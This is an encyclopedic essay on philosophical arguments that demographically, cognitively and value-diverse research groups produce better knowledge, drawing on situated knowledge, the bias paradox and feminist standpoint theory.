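# Epistemic arguments for diverse expert and research groups

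## What the arguments claim and which kinds of diversity they concern

Epistemic (knowledge-related) arguments for diversity hold that a group whose members differ in background, values or methods is more likely to reach well-founded conclusions than a group whose members are alike. The arguments mainly concern research teams and whole scientific communities, but they also apply to other groups that have to find something out, such as expert panels. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that human judgement is fallible and that only open criticism can show which beliefs are worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) counts him among the forerunners of the present debate. Feminist philosophers of science gave the idea much of its current form in the 1980s and 1990s, after critics had found assumptions about the sexes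 built into theories in biology and medicine. Management researchers and builders of mathematical models reached similar conclusions by asking what makes groups good at solving problems.

### Better knowledge and fair inclusion

Public discussion usually merges the claim that it is unjust to keep capable people out of research because of their sex, ethnicity or class with the claim that research goes better when they take part. The philosopher Carla Fehr asserts both in the University of Waterloo's *Carla Fehr feature in Waterloo News*. Neither claim follows from the other. Barring women from laboratories would wrong them even if mixed teams did no better than uniform ones, and a community can gain knowledge from diversity while treating people badly. Bueter, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2024), discusses Fehr's example of "epistemic free-riding", in which a department benefits from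 the perspectives of a few researchers from marginalised groups while employing them on poorly paid, fixed-term contracts.

The two aims can also conflict. *Social and cognitive diversity in science* (Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues, 2023) discusses the worry that people recruited to improve a group's knowledge are unfairly expected to justify their presence with some distinctive insight, which nobody asks of their majority colleagues. *Hidden Figures* (Peters, 2021) makes the more general point that a practice may help a group acquire true beliefs and still be wrong on balance, because moral or practical considerations outweigh the gain.

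### Demographic, cognitive and value diversity

Rolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity. A group has demographic diversity when its members belong to different social categories, such as gender, ethnicity, class or nationality. It has cognitive diversity when its members differ in knowledge, skills, methods or ways of approaching a problem. It has value diversity when they hold different moral, political or social values. Demographic diversity sometimes produces the other two kinds, but not automatically.

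A research team can be demographically diverse and still be nearly uniform in its methods and values. In an imaginary team, six researchers want to know why patients stop taking a drug for high blood pressure. Three are women and three are men, and they grew up in five countries, some in rich families and some in poor ones. All six took their doctorates in the same epidemiology department, and they apply the same statistical methods to insurance records. They also agree that medicine should prolong life above all else, and none of them gives much weight to a patient's wish to live without side effects. It may never occur to any of them to interview the patients, or to ask whether stopping the drug was a reasonable choice.

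Social position and values tend to go together, but only loosely. Bueter gives the example of two gay people who grow up in the same society and meet the same prejudice. One comes to support adoption by same-sex couples, while the other opposes it, having absorbed the common belief that children do best with a mother and a father.

The boundaries between these kinds of diversity are not settled. Peters counts political orientation as demographic, because people identify themselves by it, and also as cognitive when it brings information relevant to the task. Rolin and colleagues classify political commitments as value diversity, which is more useful for arguments about how values affect research. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) points out that "cognitive diversity" can mean either disagreement among a group's members or a spread of expertise. A group can have one without the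 other, since a physicist and a biologist on a joint project may agree about everything, while two physicists with identical training may disagree.

People mean different things when they call a group diverse, even with respect to a single attribute. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three notions. A group has the most egalitarian diversity when every category is present in equal numbers. It has more representative diversity the more closely its make-up matches a reference population, and more of what they call "normic" diversity the more its members depart from whatever counts as the norm. Suppose three more women replace the three men on the blood-pressure team, making it all women, in a profession where the typical researcher is a man. Egalitarian gender diversity falls from its maximum to its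 minimum, while normic diversity rises to its maximum. Evidence that balanced teams do well is therefore not evidence that teams made up entirely of people who depart from the norm do well, or vice versa.

Critics have made a related complaint about calls for diversity in psychology. *Diversity Is Diverse*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, distinguishes a broad sense of "diversity", meaning variety of any sort, from a narrow sense that covers only the demographic categories favoured by social-justice activists. The complaint is fair when an author argues that variety in general is beneficial and then recommends variety in one or two categories without showing that the benefits carry over.

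### How assumptions connect data to hypotheses

An obvious objection to all these arguments is that evidence is the same whoever looks at it. The usual reply starts from background assumptions, the beliefs that connect data to a hypothesis and make the data count as evidence for it.

The search for stellar parallax is an example from astronomy. If the Earth travels round the Sun, a nearby star should appear to shift slightly over the year against the stars behind it, as a raised finger does when viewed with one eye and then the other. Sixteenth-century astronomers could not find this shift. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the time, took its absence as evidence that the Earth stands still. Followers of Copernicus replied that the stars were so distant that the shift was too small to see. Both sides had the same observation, but what it supported depended on what they assumed about the distance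 of the stars. Brahe had a reason for his assumption, because stars look like small discs to the naked eye, and they would have to be enormous to look that size at the distances the Copernicans needed. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of a star's parallax, about a ten-thousandth of a degree, in 1838.

Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" when the same data can fit more than one hypothesis. A general reason to expect this, according to Longino (1996), is that data and hypotheses often differ in content. For example, the data may be correlations while the hypothesis is that one thing causes another, and the causal claim cannot be deduced from the correlations.

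Bueter distinguishes two versions of the thesis that evidence underdetermines theory. On the contrastive version, any theory that fits all the evidence could have a rival that fits the evidence equally well but contradicts the theory about things nobody can observe. On the holistic version, a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other beliefs about the instruments, the study design and the surrounding theory. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but not which. Arguments for diversity need only the holistic version, which is much easier to defend.

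The philosophers of science Susan Haack and Philip Kitcher have objected that underdetermination is often temporary, and that scientists can suspend judgement until better data arrive. Bessel's measurement supports their view, but it came almost three centuries after Copernicus's book, and in the meantime astronomers had to decide what to believe provisionally and what to work on. Bueter adds that new data also need interpreting, which brings in further assumptions. The philosopher Kristen Intemann raises a different objection. She grants that there is a gap between data and theory but denies that this makes values a good reason for choosing one theory over another. Her objection is sound, but a case for diversity can rest on the weaker claim that assumptions do fill the gap, and that people who all share an assumption are badly placed to notice it.

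### The value-free ideal

Some background assumptions carry contextual values, which are personal, social or cultural values as opposed to those that define good science. This puts the arguments for diversity in tension with the ideal of value-free science, although that ideal allows contextual values in some parts of science. It distinguishes discovery, which covers choosing questions and inventing hypotheses, from justification, which covers testing a hypothesis and judging how well the evidence supports it. Under the ideal, a scientist may study a disease out of sympathy for those who have it, and may refuse on moral grounds to run a harmful experiment, but may use only logic, data and epistemic values to weigh the results. The best-known list of epistemic values is Thomas Kuhn's: accuracy, consistency, fit with other accepted theories, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

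Bueter reports three reasons for the ideal of value-free science: moral and political values might lead researchers away from the truth, scientists' values might shape public decisions without a democratic mandate, and the public might stop trusting science, perhaps rightly.

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept that diversity helps discovery, because varied people propose varied hypotheses, but deny that it matters to justification, because a good test has the same result whoever runs it. Underdetermination is the main obstacle to this division, because interpreting a test result requires assumptions that may depend on values. Critics also doubt that the epistemic values are neutral. Kuhn's list of these values favours theories that fit with what a field already accepts. Longino has proposed an alternative list that includes novelty, which is the better guide in a field whose accepted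 theories are biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of science now regard the question of whether science is value-free as closed, and ask instead which values help inquiry and which hinder it.

People can favour diversity without giving up the value-free ideal. If people with different values expose one another's prejudices, diversity brings a community closer to that ideal, so even its strict defenders should want more diversity.

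### Jeong's map of the causal claims

Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, distinguishes two causal claims about how changing who does research would improve the results. One is about groups and the other is about individuals, and writers on the subject often fail to separate them.

The claim about groups is that demographic diversity brings variety in how people think, including their values and prior beliefs, and that this variety improves the group's results. Jeong finds two mechanisms for this improvement. The first is the dispersal of biases. Everyone has some bias, and no community can get rid of them all. Members who share a bias may agree on something false because of it. For instance, historians who share the same national pride may overlook relics that undermine it. When members' biases differ, agreement is more likely to come from the evidence. The second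 mechanism is that a diverse group has more methods and data, and is better able to see assumptions that others take for granted. Jeong's example is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, whose access to data on Argentina, and interest in collecting them, helped him identify and eventually explain phenomena that mainstream economics in Europe and North America had not explained.

A newcomer widens the pool only if they bring something useful and the others listen, but they can disperse biases just by being biased in an unusual direction.

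Jeong accepts that institutions seeking variety of thought should recruit for it directly and ignore social categories when the variety is in disciplinary training and methods. But Jeong argues that some assumptions, such as those specific to one gender, are accessible only through the people whose lives have formed them.

To support the claim about groups, researchers would need to show that people from different social categories differ in ways that matter to the subject, which is more likely in the study of poverty than in the study of crystals. They would also need to show that groups with this variety do better than uniform groups of equally able people. A correlation between the mix of authors on a paper and its citations does not by itself establish either point.

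The claim about individuals, which comes from standpoint theory, is that social subordination can make people better inquirers on some subjects. On Jeong's reading, the claim compares people with equal resources, setting aside the harm that poverty and exclusion do to education, funding and contacts. It also applies only to people who have developed a critical understanding of their social position, which hardship alone does not provide.

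Jeong distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, a subordinate background improves a person's capacity for inquiry across a whole field, such as development studies. In the weak version, it helps with some tasks within the field. For example, a researcher who grew up as a low-caste woman in India may understand better than her colleagues why such women struggle to get public relief after a disaster. But a degree in statistics also helps with some tasks, and nobody concludes that statisticians have a general advantage in development studies. Jeong argues that the weak version is part of the claim about groups, since it describes one more resource that a group can draw on. Some standpoint theorists would resist such a sharp division. Intemann, for example, applies the idea of epistemic advantage to communities as well as individuals.

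The difference matters when a department hires. If the strong version is true, a sceptic can answer that the department should measure each applicant's ability directly and ignore background. That answer fails against the claim about groups, because the less able of two applicants may still improve the group more.

To test the strong version, researchers would have to fix the field in advance, equalise training and resources, and compare performance across the whole field, not only on questions where an advantage is likely. Individual examples of brilliant or dull outsiders would neither confirm nor refute it. Selection could also distort the results, because people who reach a research post despite heavy obstacles may be unusually able. Researchers who made a simple comparison would then attribute the effects of talent to background.

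### Different behaviour without different thinking

Demographic diversity can also lead to better results without cognitive diversity. In *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019) describe how a group draws out and examines the knowledge scattered among its members. One member shares a piece of information, the others combine it with what they already know, and the group repeats the process with the results. Many researchers call diversity a "double-edged sword". They think that demographic differences only hinder this process, by weakening trust, and that any benefit has to come from differences in task-related knowledge.

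Steel and colleagues describe two ways demographic differences might help a group even if its members have similar knowledge and ways of thinking. People who see that a group is mixed may expect disagreement, and so prepare more thoroughly and check their information more carefully. People also tend to trust those who resemble them and to want their agreement, so members of a mixed group may find it easier to voice dissent and to hear it. Both effects depend on members noticing the diversity, as Peters stresses, and differences in religion or sexual orientation often go unnoticed. Kim, in *Collective virtue epistemology and the value of identity diversity*, likewise objects to the habit of valuing differences of identity only as a source of cognitive differences.

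This route is easier to test than the others because an experimenter can distribute task-related information independently of social category. If mixed groups still do better, variety of knowledge cannot be the reason. On the double-edged view, they should do worse. Steel and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which traders in an artificial property market all received the same information. Ethnically mixed groups priced the properties more accurately than homogeneous ones, and differences in individual skill did not explain the gap. However, the traders communicated only by buying and selling, which is very different from how a laboratory works, and Steel and colleagues knew of no study that had tested either effect on scientific teams.

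## Situated knowledge: how position shapes what people know

Demographic diversity can bring variety in how people think only if a person's place in society affects what that person knows. Feminist philosophers explain this connection with the idea of situated knowledge, a term the historian of science Donna Haraway introduced in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, Elizabeth Anderson defines it as knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. She applies the definition to everything people claim to know, and leaves open which claims are true.

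Anderson argues that people stand in different relations to what they know and to one another. Some of these relations are physical or personal. Others come from social location, a person's place in society as given by their social categories, roles and relations of power. This idea opposes an older view in which, as Bueter puts it, knowers are self-sufficient and interchangeable. On that view, any two people with working senses and equal intelligence would learn the same things from the same world.

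### How position makes a difference

Position affects what people get to observe. In a society that separates the sexes, a male ethnographer may never enter the rooms where women talk among themselves, and the men's council may refuse to admit a female one. Observers can also affect what they observe. In *Situating Feminist Epistemology*, Ashton and McKenna report studies collected by Anderson in which people's survey answers varied with the race or gender they perceived in the interviewer. Anderson concludes that a mixed team is more likely to get accurate results. The differences alone don't establish this, because they don't show which answers are accurate, but a team whose interviewers were all alike would never discover them.

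People also know some things through their own bodies. A woman who has breastfed knows what it feels like, and a male doctor who understands the physiology better than she does still lacks that knowledge. But people can have an experience without understanding it. Anderson notes that many women know that women in general are at a disadvantage but have trouble recognising it in their own lives.

Practical skills can lead to factual knowledge. An archaeologist who weaves may recognize an odd thread in an ancient cloth as a corrected mistake, while a colleague sees a pattern. Interests affect how people describe things. In Anderson's example, a thief thinks of a lock as an obstacle and its owner as protection. Background beliefs affect what people infer. A patient with chest pain may fear a heart attack, while the doctor diagnoses heartburn from the same symptoms.

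Finally, people's relations to other inquirers determine what they hear and whether anyone listens to them. A laboratory assistant may know that an instrument drifts on hot afternoons, but nobody asks her. The professor who runs the laboratory doesn't know about the drift, though he hears about rival results months before they are published.

Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, treats it as an empirical question whether a particular social location makes a difference to a given research project, and how.

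### Haraway's attack on the view from nowhere

Haraway argues mainly against the claim to see everything from no place in particular, which she calls "the god trick". She argues by analogy with vision. All seeing requires an eye or an instrument, and each registers some things and misses others. Dogs, for example, have few cells for colour vision but devote much of their brains to smell. Technicians turn a space probe's signals into colour photographs of Jupiter that look like plain records, although they depend on many choices about what to detect and how to display it. Someone who forgets those choices will mistake a partial view for a complete one.

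She also objects on moral grounds, because nobody can hold people responsible for a claim if they hide where it comes from. She thinks hiding it is easiest for those whose own position passes as normal, which in the United States of the 1980s meant white men.

Haraway rejects relativism for the same reason. She calls it the "perfect mirror twin" of the claim to total knowledge, because a person who declares all positions equal also avoids answering for any one of them. She was partly criticising feminist scholars, herself included, who had borrowed from sociologists the idea that scientific claims are moves in a struggle for power. This idea worked well against hostile science, but it left them unable to say that their own accounts were any better. She wanted to admit that every claim has a history and still aim at faithful accounts of a real world.

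Haraway's essay relies more on images than on step-by-step argument, and its analogy with vision also supports a more traditional view of objectivity. A surveyor on the ground and a satellite overhead can agree on the height of a mountain, and their agreement is a good reason to think that the height does not depend on either method. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which made the phrase familiar, the philosopher Thomas Nagel treated objectivity as a matter of degree, with a view being more objective the less it depends on the position of the person who holds it. Haraway's criticism is effective against anyone who claims to have a completely objective view, but much weaker against someone who is trying to reach a more objective one.

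### What the idea does not imply

Ashton and McKenna argue that situated knowledge is a thesis about justification, meaning what people have good reason to believe, and not, as critics often assume, the claim that truth varies with the knower. They borrow a distinction between causal and constitutive dependence from Paul Boghossian, a philosopher who defends the traditional conception of knowledge. Justification depends causally on social factors when, for example, a society's interests lead it to look for fossils and so give it evidence of dinosaurs that it would otherwise lack. It would depend on them constitutively if social factors also determined whether fossils count as evidence of dinosaurs. Boghossian accepts only causal dependence, so he has no reason to dispute the ethnographers' case, which is causal.

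Ashton and McKenna argue that some feminist philosophers, Longino among them, do accept the constitutive kind of dependence. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, objects that reality would then have to change with people's social standing. This follows only if the world alone determines which evidence supports which claims. If support also depends on background assumptions, as it seemed to in the dispute over stellar parallax, it can differ between two astronomers without any change in the stars. The argument for diverse groups can avoid this dispute because it needs only causal dependence.

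The idea also does not imply that social groups have fixed cognitive styles. Two ethnographers who reason in exactly the same way can still learn different things if they sit in different rooms. Some writers have claimed that women reason differently from men. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology* traces much of this to the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's studies of moral development in 1982. Kohlberg had studied boys almost exclusively, and his team ranked girls' typical answers, which stressed keeping relationships intact, as less mature than deducing a verdict from a principle. Gilligan thought girls' reasoning was different but not inferior, and suggested that it came from their upbringing. Many feminist philosophers reject the claim that the sexes reason differently, partly because it assumes that children grow up in much the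 same way across classes and races.

Position can shape what people know without making some positions better than others. Two people on opposite sides of a building, for example, see different walls, but neither has the better view. In *Thinking Outside-In*, Hundleby calls the claim that position shapes knowledge the "Situated Knowledge Thesis" and the claim that some positions are better the "Epistemic Advantage Thesis". Haraway believed both, which is one reason readers confuse them, but she warned against romanticising the view of the less powerful.

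### From partial views to mixed groups

Even if everyone overlooks something because of their position, people with different backgrounds may all overlook the same thing, as the imaginary blood-pressure team might, or what they separately overlook may be irrelevant to their question. The argument that a research group should combine people from different positions needs two more premises. The differences between the members' positions must bear on the question, and members must be able to communicate what they know to people who do not share their position.

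Both premises can hold for the blood-pressure team. Suppose the drug that patients keep giving up makes them urinate more often, and the team recruits a researcher who used to drive a bus. She took the drug but stopped because her route had no toilet stops. The team's insurance records show when patients stop collecting their prescriptions, but not why. Her experience is directly relevant to the team's question, and she can explain it in a sentence. Colleagues who have never driven a bus can check whether drivers give up the drug more often than office workers do. If the team were studying how the drug acts on kidney cells, the same experience would probably contribute nothing.

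Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is fairly optimistic about communication. People can take one another's word for what they cannot experience themselves, and with practice they can get better at imagining another person's perspective. She also describes how some groups hinder communication by not letting women speak, or by interrupting them, distorting their questions and refusing to treat them as experts, so these groups gain little from their diversity.

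Haraway is more cautious. She expects translation between communities to be partial and rejects the idea that the whole picture is the sum of everyone's part. Two accounts may not fit together as they stand. Where the epidemiologists record a failure to follow medical advice, the former bus driver may describe a sensible decision, and the team has to work out what to call the behavior before it can count cases.

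Another difficulty is how easily people can share what they know. If the team could learn what the bus driver knows by interviewing her for an hour, it would not need to employ her, but if nobody without her experience could understand it, employing her would not help her colleagues. The case for including someone in the group rather than consulting her is therefore strongest where nobody can tell in advance which parts of her knowledge will matter. A colleague who sits through the meetings can speak up when something sounds wrong, even if an interviewer would not have known to ask about it.

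### A proof in arithmetic

Short proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that all knowledge is situated. One example is the proof that two odd numbers always have an even sum. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* + 2, which equals 2(*m* + *n* + 1) and is therefore even. Everyone who follows these steps has the same reason to believe the theorem, whatever their gender, class or nationality. Anderson accepts this kind of example, writing that feminist epistemologists do not claim that knowledge such as "2+2=4" is gendered.

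Haraway is less willing to make exceptions. She applies her account to elementary particles as well as to social classes, and she thinks it is a caricature to portray mathematics and physics as exact, very simple kinds of knowledge. She has a point about mathematics as people practise it. Mathematicians' positions may influence which problems they think worth solving, and a reader from another branch of the subject may notice a gap that the author's close colleagues miss in a two-hundred-page proof. But that reader contributes cognitive diversity, which comes from training, and the example gives no reason to expect demographic diversity to help with checking proofs.

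Bueter likewise grants that theories in physics, chemistry and mathematics do not usually contain gender stereotypes, since photons and black holes have no gender. It seems best to decide subject by subject whether social location matters. This does not weaken the argument for mixed groups, which does not depend on all knowledge being situated.

### The bias paradox

Feminist critics of science object to male bias in research, and many also say that nobody is free of bias. The philosopher Louise Antony pointed out in 1993 that these positions are hard to combine, and named the problem the bias paradox. She restates it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), asking what basis there could be for objecting to men's partiality if impartiality is a bad ideal.

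As Engqvist sets it out, the argument starts from two claims, that all knowledge is situated and that some perspectives are less partial and distorted than others. But if the first claim is true, nobody can know that one perspective is less distorted than another, apparently because comparing them would require an impartial standard. Heikes (2004) argues in *The bias paradox* that the problem arises for anyone, feminist or not, who gives up absolute impartiality and still thinks that some perspectives are better than others.

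Some of the difficulty comes from the word "partial", which can mean either incomplete or slanted. A street map that leaves out the sewers is incomplete but still reliable for drivers, whereas a map that an estate agent has distorted to show a flat closer to the station is slanted. Even if everyone's view is incomplete, it is still reasonable to object to a slanted one. This does not fully resolve the paradox, since background assumptions can slant a view as well as limit it, and people have to rely on other assumptions to detect the slant.

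Antony replies that bias is not bad in itself. Evidence underdetermines theory, so a mind with no prior leanings would learn nothing. The linguist Noam Chomsky inferred that children are born with limits on the grammars they consider, because they master the grammar of their language by about age four just from hearing people talk. Whether a leaning helps or harms depends on the circumstances. People readily accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do, and this habit of generalising is useful to anyone walking in long grass. The same habit produces prejudice when people generalise about an unfamiliar religious group after a terrorist attack.

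On this account, male bias in science is a problem only because it leads to error. The account works well where mistakes are soon discovered, but it gives less guidance where researchers across a whole field can be wrong for decades without noticing.

Antony retains a role for objectivity, which she understands as having no preference about how an inquiry comes out. On this view, tobacco companies should not fund research on smoking because they want a particular result. To guard against such preferences, she recommends that no group with a common interest control research. She contrasts this with Longino's position, which she reads as calling for diversity of beliefs. Antony's argument concerns diversity of interests, which is closest to value diversity, and it supports demographic diversity only to the extent that people's interests follow their social categories.

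Other philosophers propose testing values against experience. In Anderson's version of this reply, as Rolin describes it, researchers who want to end sexual violence need to know how common it is, and have no motive for imagining that it has already disappeared. Their values guide what they study but do not determine what they find. However, they may still be tempted to exaggerate the problem. Rolin reports two further criticisms. Miriam Solomon points out that such tests show whether a value is useful to research, not whether it is morally right, and that bad values sometimes produce good science. Audrey Yap doubts that research will change deeply held values, because prejudices often survive contrary evidence.

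Engqvist tries to remove the contradiction by separating two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs, and objectively justified if the way it is justified tends to lead to the truth. The claim that social position affects justification is about the first kind, and the claim that some perspectives are better is about the second, so both can be true. Even with this distinction, people still need a way to check whether their own beliefs are objectively justified.

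People can make such checks from within their own social positions. Suppose a male ethnographer reports that the women of a village take no part in its politics. A female colleague sits with the women while they arrange marriages, and learns that these marriages determine which families will be allies. Her account explains why he saw no sign of the women's influence, and it predicts alliances that he can confirm by talking to the men. Both ethnographers still see the village from their own positions, but both now have good reason to prefer her account.

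## Standpoint theory: whether marginalised groups have an epistemic advantage

Standpoint theorists hold that social position affects what people know, and that on some subjects, especially the workings of power, people with little power are better placed to know than people with a lot. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the second claim the inversion thesis because it attributes an epistemic advantage to the people society is most likely to dismiss as uninformed.

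### From Marx to Hartsock

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the claim that marginalised groups have an epistemic advantage to Hegel, who thought the relation between a master and a slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Karl Marx applied a similar idea to workers under capitalism. In his account, a wage looks like a fair bargain between free people in the labour market, and an employer need never look further, but workers in the factory can find out that they produce more value than they receive in pay. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács argued that owners have every reason to see economic rules as laws of nature, whereas workers, who sell their own labour by the hour, can come to see that people made those rules and could change them. He did not think workers understood this automatically.

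Tilton and Toole write in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that Marx and Engels overlooked the caring, cleaning and childbearing that make other work possible. In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock started from that work and argued that women were better placed than men to see that male dominance is a social arrangement, because women were the ones punished for stepping outside their role. Men could more easily believe that the arrangement was natural, since the belief suited them. The argument assumes that people who are punished for breaking a rule will question it, but they may equally blame themselves.

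### The outsider within

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins added race to standpoint theory in a 1986 essay. She described black American women who worked as servants in white households, where they saw the family's life up close but knew they would never belong to it. Collins called such a person an "outsider within", and she thought that black women in sociology were in a similar position. They learned in their training what sociologists treat as normal, and could see from their own lives where it was wrong. For example, they had learned the stereotype of the black woman as a devoted family servant, but knew black women who were nothing like it.

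Wylie illustrates the idea with a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a temporary housekeeper for a rich white family in North Carolina. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she also learns about them from their rubbish and from other domestic workers in the town. She works out who committed a murder before the authorities do. The story shows how an outsider within might come to know more than her employers, but it is not evidence that real housekeepers usually do, because Neely made up the outcome.

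### Strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding turned the claim into a rule for research. She thought the value-free ideal was too weak a form of objectivity, because it leaves the origins of hypotheses unexamined, and careful testing will not remove an assumption that everyone in the field shares. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and social position as critically as they examine what they study. She proposed doing this by starting research from the lives of marginalised people.

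Starting from someone's life means taking research questions from it, not believing whatever that person says. One of Harding's examples is a woman who does a day's paid work and then a second day's work at home. A researcher who starts from her life will ask whether this arrangement comes from nature or custom, a question that may never occur to someone who comes home to a cooked meal. In another example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminist campaigns against wife-beating helped prompt research into causes of family violence such as poverty, and later into violence against children, male partners and the elderly.

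In 1997 the political theorist Susan Hekman objected that nobody had explained why research that starts from oppressed women's lives should be more objective. Wylie replies by breaking objectivity down into several virtues, including close fit with local evidence, application to a wide range of cases, consistency with other knowledge, and explanatory power. No theory can maximise them all at once. Researchers can then ask which virtues matter for a particular project and whether a certain social position helps to achieve them. This is a good reply, but it makes standpoint theory much more modest, because the answer can change from one project to the next.

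### What a standpoint theory has to specify

According to Elizabeth Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete standpoint theory must specify whose position is better, on which subjects, compared with whose, and what about the position makes it better. She also asks what kind of superiority the theory claims, and whether a person has to occupy the position to share in it. Her four main questions have the following answers in the theories described so far.

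| | Whose position | About what | Compared with whom | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Lukács | Wage workers | How capitalism works | Owners of capital | Workers see production from the inside and gain nothing from the official account of it |
| Hartsock | Women | Male dominance | Men | Women do unpaid as well as paid work, and meet the sanctions that keep them in their role |
| Collins | Black women in the United States | How race, gender and class work together | White women, and men of any race | They have to live in two social worlds |

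None of these theories implies that subordinated groups know more about chemistry, but the early theories were still ambitious. Anderson, quoted in Tilton (2024), *That's Above My Paygrade*, writes that they credited the standpoint of the subordinated with revealing basic social regularities, showing that people can change social arrangements, and representing the world in relation to universal human interests. The last claim is the hardest to defend, since the interests of different oppressed groups can conflict.

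### Wylie's two disclaimers

Standpoint theorists disagree about a great deal, but Wylie finds that they all reject two views: that oppressed people automatically know more or know better, and that all members of a social category share an essence. She doubts that any of the main theorists ever held either view, although critics have often attributed both to them.

The suspicion about essences had some basis in Hartsock's early work, which drew on a psychoanalytic theory of how mothers raise girls and boys. Harding pointed out in 1986 that the traits this theory attributed to women were very similar to those other writers attributed to Africans of both sexes. The traits are therefore unlikely to come from being a woman. But if women have no common essence, and their lives differ with class and race, it is unclear why they should have a common advantage. Collins's work partly responded to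 this problem. Tilton and Toole argue that her own theory has the same problem, since black women's lives also differ with class, sexuality and disability.

The usual solution is the achievement thesis, according to which people gain a standpoint only by working it out, normally together and during political struggle. The standard example is the consciousness-raising group of the 1970s, in which women compared their experiences and looked for patterns. Differences between members help such a group because they give it more to compare.

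Wylie's own field, archaeology, is a difficult case for the view that all the benefit comes from an achieved standpoint. Women did most of the early research on gender in past societies, and these women belonged to the first generations of archaeologists in which more than 20 per cent were women. Yet nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism. Wylie concludes that simply being women in a very masculine profession had made some of these researchers notice questions that their predecessors had missed. The literature on standpoints seldom provides such evidence from a real research community. However, this evidence does not isolate the effect of women's presence, because feminism was changing the wider society in the same years and may have influenced archaeologists who rejected the label.

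### Where the advantage might come from

The simplest argument is that people who suffer from something see more of it. Tilton notes that a woman usually has better evidence than her male colleagues about whether their department is sexist, because she has to deal with any sexism there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Terri Elliott, in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp.

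Experience of this kind is reliable but narrow. The philosopher Uma Narayan, on whom Wylie draws, points out that oppression often deprives people of the education they would need to explain it. Workers in a Mexican border factory know how managers get more work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia, or whether it will go to Indonesia next. Tilton objects that the argument gives oppression no special role, because car mechanics also know more about cars than other people do. That is a problem for a philosopher who wants a distinctive theory of oppression, but it matters much less to a research team, since a team studying cars has good reason to consult mechanics.

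Motive is another possible source of epistemic advantage. People whom a social system harms have a reason to find out how it works, and people who benefit from it may prefer not to know. The philosopher Charles Mills described white Americans as actively maintaining their ignorance of racism. But a motive to investigate doesn't guarantee a correct result. Someone who expects to find discrimination may stop looking for other explanations too early. People who are harmed may also have a reason not to investigate. For example, a person who has to keep a humiliating job may find it easier not to think about the humiliation. Motive is therefore a better argument for putting people with opposed interests on the same team than for trusting one side.

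A more distinctive argument is that marginalised people need to understand those with power over them. A servant may lose her job if she misjudges her employer's mood, a risk the employer doesn't face. Under colonial rule the Māori had to learn English, but few colonists had to learn Māori. The dominant group also gets worse evidence, because subordinates often hide what they think. Tilton quotes a black American folk poem that Mills cites, about having "one mind for white folks to see" and another for oneself. A white employer who relies on what his black staff tell him may sincerely believe they are content.

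This asymmetry is real, but it depends on contact with the powerful. A housekeeper learns a lot about the family she works for and little about the bank the father runs. People who live and work entirely apart from the powerful, as many very poor people do, may have no such insight. The argument works best for go-betweens such as servants, nurses, secretaries and interpreters, who are not always the most oppressed members of a society.

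Finally, members of a group can pool what they know and invent words for it. Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, left her job after a senior scientist had repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not describe what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and the office refused her claim. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to show that a person can suffer a wrong and lack the concept she needs to explain it (retold in Vanello, 2025, *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*). Women developed the concept that Wood's experience alone had not given her by meeting, comparing similar experiences and naming them sexual harassment.

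Once a concept has a name, outsiders can learn it, so an advantage from shared concepts tends to shrink as those concepts spread. The advantage lasts longer where outsiders do not listen, a situation Jingyi Wu has simulated. Networks can also pass on mistakes, and a group that meets to confirm what its members already believe may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### A contingent advantage

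The philosopher Lidal Dror concludes that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression, but only because they usually have more relevant experience and stronger motives. He denies that any of this knowledge is in principle unavailable to others. Vanello gives a full account of his argument. Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the American civil rights movement who knows every fact, including the moral facts, about the oppression of black people in the United States, but does not know what it feels like to be a black woman who faces discrimination. Dror thinks it would be absurd to say that she therefore fails to understand how racism works. In his view, oppression is wrong mostly because of how people treat others, for example by restricting their freedom, and anyone can study that.

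The example of Jane is less useful than it looks because it stipulates that she has all the facts, and the dispute is partly about whether anyone could get them all without the experience. Even if Dror is right about Jane, real research teams have only a few of the facts and have to decide where to look for the rest. His own account implies that people with first-hand experience are a good place to start.

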